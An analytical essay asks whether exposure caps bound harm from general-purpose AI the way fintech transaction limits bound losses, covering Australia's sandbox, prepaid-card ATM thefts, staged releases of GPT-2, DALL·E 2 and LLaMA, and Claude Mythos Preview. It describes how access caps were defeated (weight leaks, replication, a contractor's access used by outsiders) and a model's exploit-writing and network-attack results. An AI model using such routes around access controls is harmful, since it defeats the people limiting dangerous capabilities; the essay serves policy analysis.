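# Can exposure caps bound harm from general-purpose AI the way transaction limits bound fintech risk?

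## What an exposure cap is and how it bounds losses in fintech

An exposure cap limits how many people may use a product, how often, for what purposes, or how much freedom the product has to act. For about ten years, financial regulators have used such caps to let companies try out new financial technology ("fintech") before meeting every licensing rule. For example, a start-up might be limited to a hundred customers, each putting in no more than a few thousand dollars. The regulator then knows in advance the most that customers could lose in total if the product turns out to be worthless. Such a maximum on total harm is called a bound.

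Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also limit access to their systems, and some governments have begun to copy finance's trial arrangements for AI. In finance, limits bound losses because of simple arithmetic and a few facts about money. Those facts are easy to overlook because they are nearly always true of money, but where they don't hold, a limit may not bound harm.

### General-purpose AI and four ways to limit it

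General-purpose AI can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The same model can draft letters, write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. The possible harms are as varied as the uses, so a developer cannot list them all before release.

An account is the record a provider uses to tell one customer from another, usually a login tied to an email address or phone number and often to a payment card. Providers limit use by account because accounts are easier for their systems to count than people. One person can open several accounts, and thousands of a company's staff can use a single account.

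An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers. Businesses build products on APIs, so a single API account may pass along questions from a very large number of people who have no dealings with the model's developer.

A user cap limits which people or organisations may use a model, or how many. A developer might open a new model to fifty companies it has vetted, or let people in gradually from a waiting list. This is the nearest AI equivalent of limiting a fintech start-up to a hundred customers.

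A query cap limits how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an account can use in a given time. Providers also call it a rate limit or a quota. They would need one even if nobody misused their models, because every answer takes computing power.

A domain cap limits the subjects or tasks a model will help with. The developer can train the model to refuse questions about making a pathogen more contagious, for instance, or offer a service that does only one job, as in Utah's prescription pilot. Either way, a person or program has to decide what each request is really about, and users can disguise their requests.

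An autonomy cap limits what an AI agent may do, spend or reach without a person's approval. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs, sending email or placing orders. A spending limit on an agent's payment card is an autonomy cap, and the only kind of AI cap set in dollars. Other AI caps are set in terms of people, messages, topics or permissions.

### The Australian sandbox

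A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product on real customers with some of the usual rules relaxed. In many sandboxes, the regulator negotiates the terms with each firm. Australia's is more useful here because its limits are numbers in a legal text, so anyone can check what they add up to.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, opened the first version of the scheme in December 2016. When ASIC announced it, commissioner John Price said no other major jurisdiction let a business start testing just by notifying the regulator, without an individual application. Since nobody vetted the firms case by case, much of the protection had to come from the limits.

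Under the legal instrument, ASIC (2016), a firm without a licence could advise on or deal in only payment facilities issued by authorised banks, simple managed funds, quoted securities, and two kinds of household insurance. It could serve at most 100 retail clients, who are ordinary consumers and get more legal protection than professional or wealthy "wholesale" clients. Each product for a retail client could be worth at most A$10,000, or A$50,000 for insurance, and all the products together could be worth at most A$5 million. The firm got one 12-month testing period and could never apply for another.

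The bound comes from those numbers in a few steps. Write N for the largest number of clients allowed, L for the most that each may have at stake, and T for the limit on the total. No client can lose more than that client put in, and no client may put in more than L. There are at most N clients, so their losses cannot add up to more than N × L. Separately, everything the clients put in cannot come to more than T, so their losses cannot either. Both ceilings hold at once and the lower one decides:

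total loss ≤ the smaller of N × L and T

With 100 clients at A$10,000 each, N × L is A$1 million, well under the A$5 million total. So A$1 million is the most that retail clients could lose on investments through one firm. This ceiling doesn't depend on the probability of loss, so it would hold even if the firm were incompetent or dishonest and every product became worthless at once. Insurers limit their losses in the same way when they write a maximum payout into a policy.

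The bound on losses depends mostly on the assumption that no client can lose more than they put in. A client who buys A$10,000 of shares with their own money can lose at most that amount, but one who borrows to buy shares, or sells certain derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), can lose several times the original stake. The 2016 list included neither kind of product, and the rules that replaced it in 2020 bar derivatives and margin lending (lending to buy securities), even for wholesale clients.

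The A$1 million figure also depends on how the A$10,000 limit is read. The instrument applies the limit to the value of "the product", so one client could buy three products at A$10,000 each. ASIC's guide to the exemption, as reproduced by the law firm Hall & Wilcox in *Fintech startup licensing exemptions released by ASIC*, instead limits each retail client's exposure. The A$1 million figure holds on the guide's reading, but on a strict reading of the instrument, L is not a limit per person and only the A$5 million total remains. That total is also the only protection on the wholesale side, where the firm could have any number of clients with any amount each. For insurance, the two ceilings are the same, since 100 policies at A$50,000 come to A$5 million.

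### What the enhanced sandbox changed

In September 2020 the Australian Government replaced ASIC's exemption with an "enhanced" sandbox. The *Explanatory Statement* (Australian Government, 2020) gives its aim as bringing new services to market faster and at lower cost while keeping dispute resolution and compensation for consumers. The main limits compare as follows.

| | 2016 exemption | Enhanced sandbox |
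|---|---|---|
| Retail clients | 100 | No limit |
| Limit for each retail client | A$10,000 per product; A$50,000 for insurance | A$10,000 in all, but none for insurance, pensions, or banks' deposit and payment products |
| Total per firm | A$5 million | A$5 million, including related companies and past tests |
| How insurance counts towards the total | Sum insured | Gross written premium |
| Length of a test | 12 months, once | 24 months for each kind of service and product |

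The law firm McCullough Robertson (2020) listed the permitted number of retail and wholesale clients as "Unlimited." Without a limit on the number of clients (N), multiplying N by the per-client limit (L) no longer gives a ceiling, so only the total cap (T) bounds losses. The ceiling for retail investors in one firm's test therefore rose from A$1 million to A$5 million, which 500 clients with A$10,000 each would reach. The Australian Government's *Corporations (FinTech Sandbox Australian Financial Services Licence Exemption) Regulations 2020* (2020) did fix the earlier loose wording about products, and makes clear that A$10,000 is the total one client may commit through one provider.

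The rules are also designed to stop firms from collecting several allowances. The A$5 million limit covers a firm's related companies and every earlier test, only one company in a group may use the exemption at a time, and ASIC may refuse a firm if it reasonably believes the firm's purpose is to continue someone else's expired exemption. The 24-month period cannot be paused or reset. A firm that breaks one of the exposure limits automatically loses all its exemptions. These rules bound the loss from one corporate group but not from the sandbox as a whole, because any number of unrelated firms may test at once, each with its own A$5 million limit, and one consumer may be a client of several.

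For insurance, the cap's effect depends on how each policy is counted. In 2016 a policy counted towards the total at its sum insured, the most it would pay out. Since 2020 it has counted at its premium. Suppose a household pays A$500 a year to insure belongings for A$50,000. A hundred such policies would have reached the A$5 million cap under the old rule. The new rule allows ten thousand, which carry A$500 million of cover. If the firm steers clients to policies that exclude flood damage and their street then floods, each household bears the loss of its furniture, which is worth much more than the A$500 counted towards the cap.

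The danger is smaller than that comparison suggests. Australia's prudential regulator must have authorised the insurer behind the policy, so claims do not depend on the start-up's solvency, and ten thousand homes seldom flood at once. The firm must also normally carry professional indemnity insurance to compensate clients for its breaches. ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, a guide for applicants, gives the minimum cover as A$1 million. These facts make a large loss unlikely or help clients recover part of it, but they do not limit losses to A$5 million. For insurance, the 2020 limit works as a cap on how much business the firm does but does not bound what clients can lose.

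### Five conditions

The Australian case already contains most of what has to be true before a cap can bound a loss. Stated generally, there are five conditions:

1. The cap counts the loss itself, or something that the loss cannot exceed.
2. The loss stays with the people the cap counts.
3. Nobody can hold many allowances.
4. Nobody can copy the thing that the cap limits.
5. The people the cap limits cannot change it.

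Ordinary payments, such as those made by contactless card, come close to meeting all of them. Until March 2026, UK rules let a cardholder pay up to £100 at a time by tapping, without a PIN. The bank then had to ask for the PIN after either a cumulative £300 or five payments in a row, according to the law firm Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*. Someone who found a lost card could therefore spend at most £300 if the bank used the cumulative limit, or £500 if it used the five-payment limit. This is the Australian formula on a smaller scale, with payments in place of clients.

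A payment limit is in pounds and so is the loss from a stolen card, which settles the matter of units. The loss also stays more or less where it starts. UK banks have to refund customers for unauthorised payments, so the cost passes from the cardholder to the bank, but it does not grow on the way, and no stranger is poorer because of it. (The fit is imperfect. A thief can spend the proceeds on something that hurts other people, and a payment limit does nothing about that.)

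Each bank card has its own spending allowance, so someone with ten cards has ten allowances, as does a thief who has stolen ten. But banks check customers' identities before opening accounts, which makes it very hard to get a thousand cards honestly, and each additional card adds a known amount to the possible loss. Card numbers are easy to copy, but copying them does a thief little good as long as the bank keeps the balance, because every copy draws on the same account. Spending £50 with one copy leaves £50 less for all the others.

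The last condition normally holds because the limit is stored on the computers of the bank or its payment processor, where cardholders and thieves can't reach it, although some thieves did in 2012.

### The prepaid-card thefts

A prepaid debit card is loaded with a fixed sum and stops working when that sum is spent, so losing one seems less risky than losing other cards. Employers use them to pay wages, and charities use them to distribute disaster relief. But between late 2012 and early 2013, a criminal organisation used prepaid debit cards to steal about $45 million from cash machines in two operations, prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted* (2013).

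Criminals called the method an "unlimited operation", and it took months to prepare. Hackers broke into the networks of companies that process card payments, found prepaid card accounts, raised their balances and effectively removed their withdrawal limits. They then sent the card numbers and PINs to trusted associates around the world, whose crews wrote the data onto the magnetic stripes of other cards, such as gift cards, and used them to withdraw cash from ATMs. The hackers stayed inside the processors' networks and watched the withdrawals.

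The first theft, on 22 December 2012, used cards from the National Bank of Ras Al-Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates. Crews in about 20 countries made more than 4,500 withdrawals and took roughly $5 million. The second theft began on the afternoon of 19 February 2013 and used cards from the Bank of Muscat in Oman. In about ten hours, crews in 24 countries made some 36,000 withdrawals, nearly 3,000 of them by the New York crew, and took around $40 million.

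These were allegations when the department published them, but the organiser, Ercan Findikoglu, pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received eight years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years* adds an earlier operation, in February 2011, which brought the losses to more than $55 million. It also says that the hackers succeeded by manipulating the administrator privileges on the processors' networks. An earlier release, the department's *Alleged Mastermind of Global Cybercrime Campaigns Extradited to the United States*, specifies that they had breached the controls that enforced the withdrawal limits.

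The condition about who can change the limit failed first, and that caused the others to fail. Copied cards had been harmless while every copy shared one small balance. Once the balance was inflated, each copy could be used to withdraw more money. The loss also shifted from the people whose money was on the cards to the banks and processors, which had paid out real cash against balances that did not exist.

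Some limits remained even after the caps on the cards were gone. Both thefts averaged about $1,100 a withdrawal, so the crews still had to go from machine to machine, and the total depended on how many people they could send out before somebody shut the cards down. But no regulator or bank had chosen those limits, and nobody could have calculated the $45 million total beforehand. The prepaid card caps had constrained ordinary thieves until they were removed, but a software cap is only as reliable as the security of the system that enforces it.

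### The UK gives up its fixed contactless limit

A regulator can also remove a cap it decides it no longer needs. In December 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decided to let banks and payment companies with strong fraud controls choose their own limits for contactless payments, and announced this in *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) contains the formal change, which replaced the fixed limits with a "risk-based exemption" from 19 March 2026.

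The FCA's case rested partly on fraud figures. Its *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025), which opened the consultation, cited an estimate from the banking trade body UK Finance that contactless fraud runs at about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. The comparison is encouraging, but banks recorded the contactless figure while the £100 limit was in force, which restricted how much a thief could take with each tap. The figure is therefore good evidence that contactless fraud was low with the cap, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without one.

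The regulator had a better reason to feel safe, which is that banks must still refund customers for unauthorised payments. A bank that sets its limit carelessly therefore bears the cost itself, and the FCA expects the new freedom to push firms towards better fraud prevention. Under the FCA's amended guidance, a significant rise in fraud could be a sign that a firm's payments no longer qualify for the exemption, according to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026), a law firm's summary.

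Little changed for shoppers. The FCA expected most firms to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, and UK Finance's *Contactless cards information* told customers the same, giving the limits then in use as £100 for a payment and £300 before a PIN. The legal change is considerable, though. Before March 2026, the rules capped how much a thief could take through contactless payments. They now require firms to keep fraud low on average and to notice when it rises, but each bank decides the most a thief can take. This is a reasonable trade when the losses are small, financial, quickly visible on a statement, and borne by a company that can afford to refund them, but it would be much worse for a loss that nobody can refund.

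### What ten years of sandboxes have shown

The FCA announced the first fintech sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. The legal scholar Wolf-Georg Ringe, who wants sandboxes for AI too, makes a plausible case for them. He argues that products get to market sooner because firms face less legal uncertainty, that regulators can adjust a sandbox far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and that supervised testing catches dangers before the wider public is exposed to them. Regulators and firms also learn from each other. In a 2017 review of its own sandbox, the FCA reported that firms got to market faster and raised money more easily, and it was pleased with the safeguards it had developed with them.

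Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed the first decade of evidence and found it thin, with almost nothing on whether sandboxes leave customers better off or make the financial system safer. Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington and a long-standing critic of sandboxes, does not dispute that they help the firms inside them. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared access to capital, survival and patents among British sandbox firms and concluded that sandboxes help young fintech companies raise money and innovate. But they could not rule out that investors were simply treating admission as an endorsement, and they warned that their results did not show sandboxes to be good for society overall.

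The studies she reviews also don't compare customers' losses with a limit. Australia's A$5 million ceiling is believable because of the arithmetic and the legal text, and the international record of sandboxes provides very little evidence for or against it.

Allen also reports how limits can weaken over time. Doug Sarro, another law professor, studied the sandboxes that Canadian provincial regulators ran for cryptocurrency trading platforms. When the trial periods ended, the platforms still could not comply with the ordinary law. Enforcing it would have closed the businesses, and the regulators instead let the special terms continue. Allen thinks this will happen often, because a company with staff and customers is much harder to shut than one that has not yet opened. She also worries that a regulator who has picked a firm for its sandbox starts to want that firm to succeed. A cap can therefore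 fail without being hacked, because a firm that cannot change it may become important enough that the regulator changes it. Canada's experience supports Australia's rule that the 24 months cannot be extended.

A 2019 report for the United Nations, written with a Cambridge research centre, found that regulatory sandboxes were neither necessary nor sufficient for bringing more people into the financial system. It also found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox takes. An attempt at a cross-border sandbox drew 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

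Lawmakers are still copying the sandbox model for AI. Britain and Norway already have AI sandboxes that deal with privacy law. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. Allen opposes the move. She argues that relaxing rules makes most sense in industries with little innovation, and that generative AI already has more investment than it can use. She also cites the error rates of AI models from 2024 and doubts about their usefulness, but that part of her argument has weakened as the models have improved. Her objection that firms collect the benefits of relaxed rules while the public carries the risk does not depend on how good the models are.

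Neither Ringe nor Allen addresses a more basic difficulty with bounding harm. The ceiling on losses in the Australian sandbox comes from the figures in its rules, not from its legal form as a sandbox. An AI sandbox can easily limit the number of participants (N), for example by admitting a hundred testers and closing after two years, but it is much less clear what would limit the loss per participant (L). A fintech start-up's client who hands over A$10,000 can lose that amount. A person who tests an AI model hands over no stake that limits the possible harm, and the harm may fall on someone else.

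### A bound and a lower expected loss

Without an L, a cap may still be worth having because it can make harm rarer or smaller on average. Much of the confusion about exposure caps comes from treating this reduction as a bound. If each of n users has a probability p of causing some harm, and the harm has an average size s when it happens, the expected loss is n × p × s. Cutting the number of users by 90% cuts the expected loss by 90%, provided the remaining users are no more dangerous than the ones who left. But the largest possible loss depends on the worst that a single user can do, and if that has no limit, the total has none either, however few users there are.

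Contactless cards show the difference between expected loss and maximum loss. At a fraud rate of 1.3p per £100, a bank should expect to lose about 13p on £1,000 of contactless spending. Under the old rules, the most it could lose on one stolen card was £300, if it limited the total value of payments rather than their number. Better fraud detection reduces the expected loss without changing the maximum, while a lower card limit reduces the maximum and probably the expected loss too.

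Suppose an AI developer opens a model to a thousand randomly chosen people instead of a million. The expected harm falls a thousandfold, which few other safety measures could match. If one of the million would have used the model to do a billion dollars of damage, that person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, but if chosen would still do a billion dollars of damage.

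## Staged release of GPT-2, DALL·E 2 and LLaMA, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI, then a little-known research lab, was one of the first developers to limit access to a general-purpose model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. The results were sometimes convincing, but sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

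Researchers normally published new models in full, including the weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights, training data and training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news stories, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam as possible misuses. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences, a much more modest aim than capping harm.

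### GPT-2 in four sizes

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a plan it called staged release. The term covers any release that starts with a few users, or with a weaker version of the model, and widens access later. OpenAI did both with GPT-2, releasing larger and larger versions to the public over nine months while selected research partners studied the full model before its release.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
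|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people how credible they found each model's text. The largest version was twice the size of the one before it but scored barely higher, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for publishing it.

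By then the restriction had largely stopped working. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the academic team behind Grover, a similar text generator, had chosen to stage their own releases.

Later the same month, a group at Brown University published a full-size copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no language modelling experience had reproduced many of OpenAI's results. The students adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the missing training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The resulting model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets tested. The group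 argued that publishing it would help defenders, because large language models were the best available tools for spotting text written by such models.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 from the public for a little over six months. It knew that others had released larger models since August, but it completed its staged release anyway to give future developers a complete test case. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the final release on 5 November.

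In its final report, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. But its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of the model on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and produced usable synthetic propaganda with them. In an earlier Cornell study, a person first picked out GPT-2's better news articles, as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

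### DALL·E 2 and its open rival

OpenAI had more control over DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so users never held the weights and the company could count both users and images. In April 2022, OpenAI opened a preview to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, with a waiting list for everyone else. On 18 May, it announced that it would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*).

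Users had made more than 3 million images by then. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed the accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be fewer than 1,500 flagged images and at most about 450 confirmed violations. The rate is low, but it excludes anything the filters missed. OpenAI had also hand-picked some of the users and had asked users not to share realistic faces.

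OpenAI admitted 1,000 people a week for two months, a rate at which reaching a million would have taken 19 years, before it sped up access to DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), published on 20 July, promised invitations to a million people over the following weeks. Each would get 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month afterwards, with one credit buying up to four images. Users could buy another 115 credits for $15, or about three cents an image, and OpenAI announced no limit on purchases, so the credits capped free use but not total use.

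OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 1.5 million people were by then making over 2 million images a day. If the May rate still held and users shared every image, reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day. The number of violations can therefore keep growing even if the rate of abuse stays constant and very low.

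Stability AI, a London company, also began with a staged release of its rival image generator, Stable Diffusion. It gave the weights to approved researchers, and more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI published the weights for everyone (Willison, 2022). Anyone with a good enough graphics card could then make images at home without an account or a waiting list.

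Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* came with two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a filter for unwanted images, which users could adjust. Neither did much to limit a determined user. OpenAI was blocking attempts to depict public figures, but people could still make the same requests to Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

People were making such images even before the official release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered the model as a hosted service. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, describes users of the anonymous message board 4chan making pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model. The entry rests on a single news report, but it describes the clearest observed harm from these early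 releases, and the victims had never used the product.

### LLaMA's week of controlled access

Meta tried to limit who could use LLaMA while still giving those users the weights. *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, announced a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for copies, and Meta decided case by case.

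The cap lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, which transfers files directly between users' computers. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model yet available to the public. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. Meta acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its release strategy.

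Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because ordinary people still had little access to LLaMA while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. That June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded an explanation from Meta and complained of minimal vetting and safeguards (Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The warnings concerned fraud, malware and other crimes that the model might assist, and neither the senators nor CyberScoop identified a victim. CyberScoop's example of actual use was a researcher getting LLaMA to imitate Star Trek characters.

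### Rebuilt models and leaked weights

A cap can bound harm only if nobody can copy what it limits. GPT-2 didn't meet that condition because other people built an equivalent, and LLaMA didn't because its weights leaked. Stable Diffusion is an example of both problems, since it was a substitute for DALL·E 2 and its own weights then leaked.

Rebuilding a model takes money, skill and time, and the original developer can make it harder by withholding details, as OpenAI did with its training data. Whoever succeeds still has to decide whether to publish. In August 2019 several groups had working copies of GPT-2 but had kept the largest versions private, so OpenAI could still try to persuade them not to publish.

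One careless or dishonest recipient, or one insecure server, is enough to leak a model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, each approved researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, independently of the others. With N researchers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 10% for 100 researchers and 63% for 1,000. A cap on users is therefore weak protection when every user gets a complete copy. DALL·E 2's millionth user did not add to this risk, because OpenAI never gave users the weights.

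Nobody can undo a leak once copies have spread. A bank can cancel a copied card, but a developer can't disable a copy of a model's weights, which contains everything needed to run the model, even offline. Meta could ask GitHub to remove a copy but could not reach the ones on private disks, and any of those could supply new downloads. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that people who host a model locally need not face any limit on how much text they generate, and that outsiders may be unable to monitor them at all. The developer can't install a better filter on those copies either. In their letter, the U.S. senators contrasted centralised models, which can adapt to abuse, with released ones that "will always be available to bad actors".

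A rebuilt model is as permanent as a leaked one once its makers publish it. But rebuilding gives more warning, because a developer can watch rivals catch up over months, while a leak can end a cap on any day.

### Whether the delays were worth having

Supporters of staged release say that it provided time and information. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, describes the time as meant for testing GPT-2 for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. There is good evidence that developers learned something. OpenAI's partners measured how persuasive GPT-2 was and how hard its text was to detect. DALL·E 2's first users flagged biased and sensitive images, which OpenAI used to design and check a fix.

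Critics thought the precaution excessive even in 2019. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

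Jack Clark, who helped run the staged release of GPT-2 as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, criticized it in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. He thinks OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, and that abuse at scale required tools that anyone could use. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked people into copying it, and that a normal release might have led to fewer replicas.

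The lack of observed harm under a release cap is only weak evidence that the critics were right, because it could mean either that the model was harmless or that the cap worked. The low rate of contactless card fraud in Britain under a £100 limit was hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If a dangerous model under a tight cap would cause no visible harm 90% of the time, and a harmless one would never cause any, then seeing no harm lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 47%. Once the model is freely available, a dangerous one might cause no visible harm only 30% of the time, and seeing no harm would then lower the probability from 50% to 23%.

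The years after November 2019, when the full model was public and anyone could misuse it, are better evidence of how dangerous GPT-2 was than the nine months of staged release. The serious trouble Clark describes still came from later systems. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were probably overstated, at least about timing. I am less sure they were overstated about severity, because misuse of text generators is hard to see.

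OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but the company thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be usable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, but that data on its prevalence and severity were still limited.

None of this can safely be assumed to hold for stronger models. GPT-2's fairly harmless record in public is weak evidence about a model that can find software flaws. A developer who waits for harm before limiting access may be unable to withdraw the weights afterwards. Staging produced useful information whether or not the original fears were justified, and it delayed public access by a few months.

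### How long a user cap can last

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag was about six months for GPT-2 and, if Stable Diffusion counts as a match, a little over four months for DALL·E 2. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest closed ones. A more exact figure depends on the tests used, and an average over many tests can hide the fact that open models have already caught up in a dangerous skill.

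The lag before a comparable open-weight model appears limits how long a user cap can keep an ability scarce. If a developer admits only fifty vetted companies and the lag is six months, everyone else can expect to have the ability after about that long, however carefully the developer vets. Keeping the cap for another year would still control who uses that particular model, but no longer who has the ability. The developer can also cap its next model, so a series of caps may keep the newest abilities restricted almost continuously while older ones become public. The restricted releases of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have to be useful before comparable open-weight models appear.

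The window can be shorter than the average lag suggests. A leak can end it early, as one did for LLaMA after a week, and rivals may catch up faster by training on a closed model's answers. The ability may also spread without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An open-weight model that reaches the same level months later may lack those protections, or its users may be able to remove them.

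Hardware requirements slow the spread somewhat. Stable Diffusion needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, but Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, took at least $200,000 worth of processors. People can rent processors instead of buying them, and costs fall quickly. Clark estimated that training GPT-2, which cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019, would have cost about $250 in 2024. In May of that year, Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how to train the smallest version, the only one that OpenAI had at first thought safe to publish, for $20.

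## Claude Mythos Preview and other releases limited to selected users in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic gave it to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The value of the user cap therefore depended on how long the defenders' head start lasted and how much they repaired in that time.

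### Who got access and what the model could do

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service and never held its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off a user, which Meta could not do once LLaMA had leaked.

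Anthropic reported that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that developers did not know about, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

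*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, provides evidence independent of Anthropic's account of its own product. The institute is a UK government body that tests advanced models. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, and no model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

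No defenders were watching the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Unauthorised access on the first day

A handful of people in a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) gives the date of Bloomberg's report as 21 April, by which time the group had been using the model for two weeks.

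The group's members made a hobby of tracking down unreleased AI models. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* says they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of their access. The press accounts describe the group's motive as curiosity and do not connect it with any attack. Anthropic said it was investigating. A spokesperson said the breach had stayed within the contractor's environment and had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

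The number of organisations with access was a poor guide to how many people could let an outsider in. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Fortune's reporting, puts the number of individuals with access in the thousands. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" at that scale. If each of 3,000 people had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one intrusion that month would be about 26%.

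Lindner also thought that if hobbyists had got in, foreign states almost certainly had too. Nobody has published evidence for this guess, but it is plausible, since an intelligence service has better means of getting in than a chat group and no reason to show a journalist that it has done so.

The intrusion was still easier to contain than LLaMA's leak, because the group had no copy of the model and Anthropic could end its access. But Anthropic could do so only after learning of the intrusion, and the public found out because the people responsible talked to a reporter.

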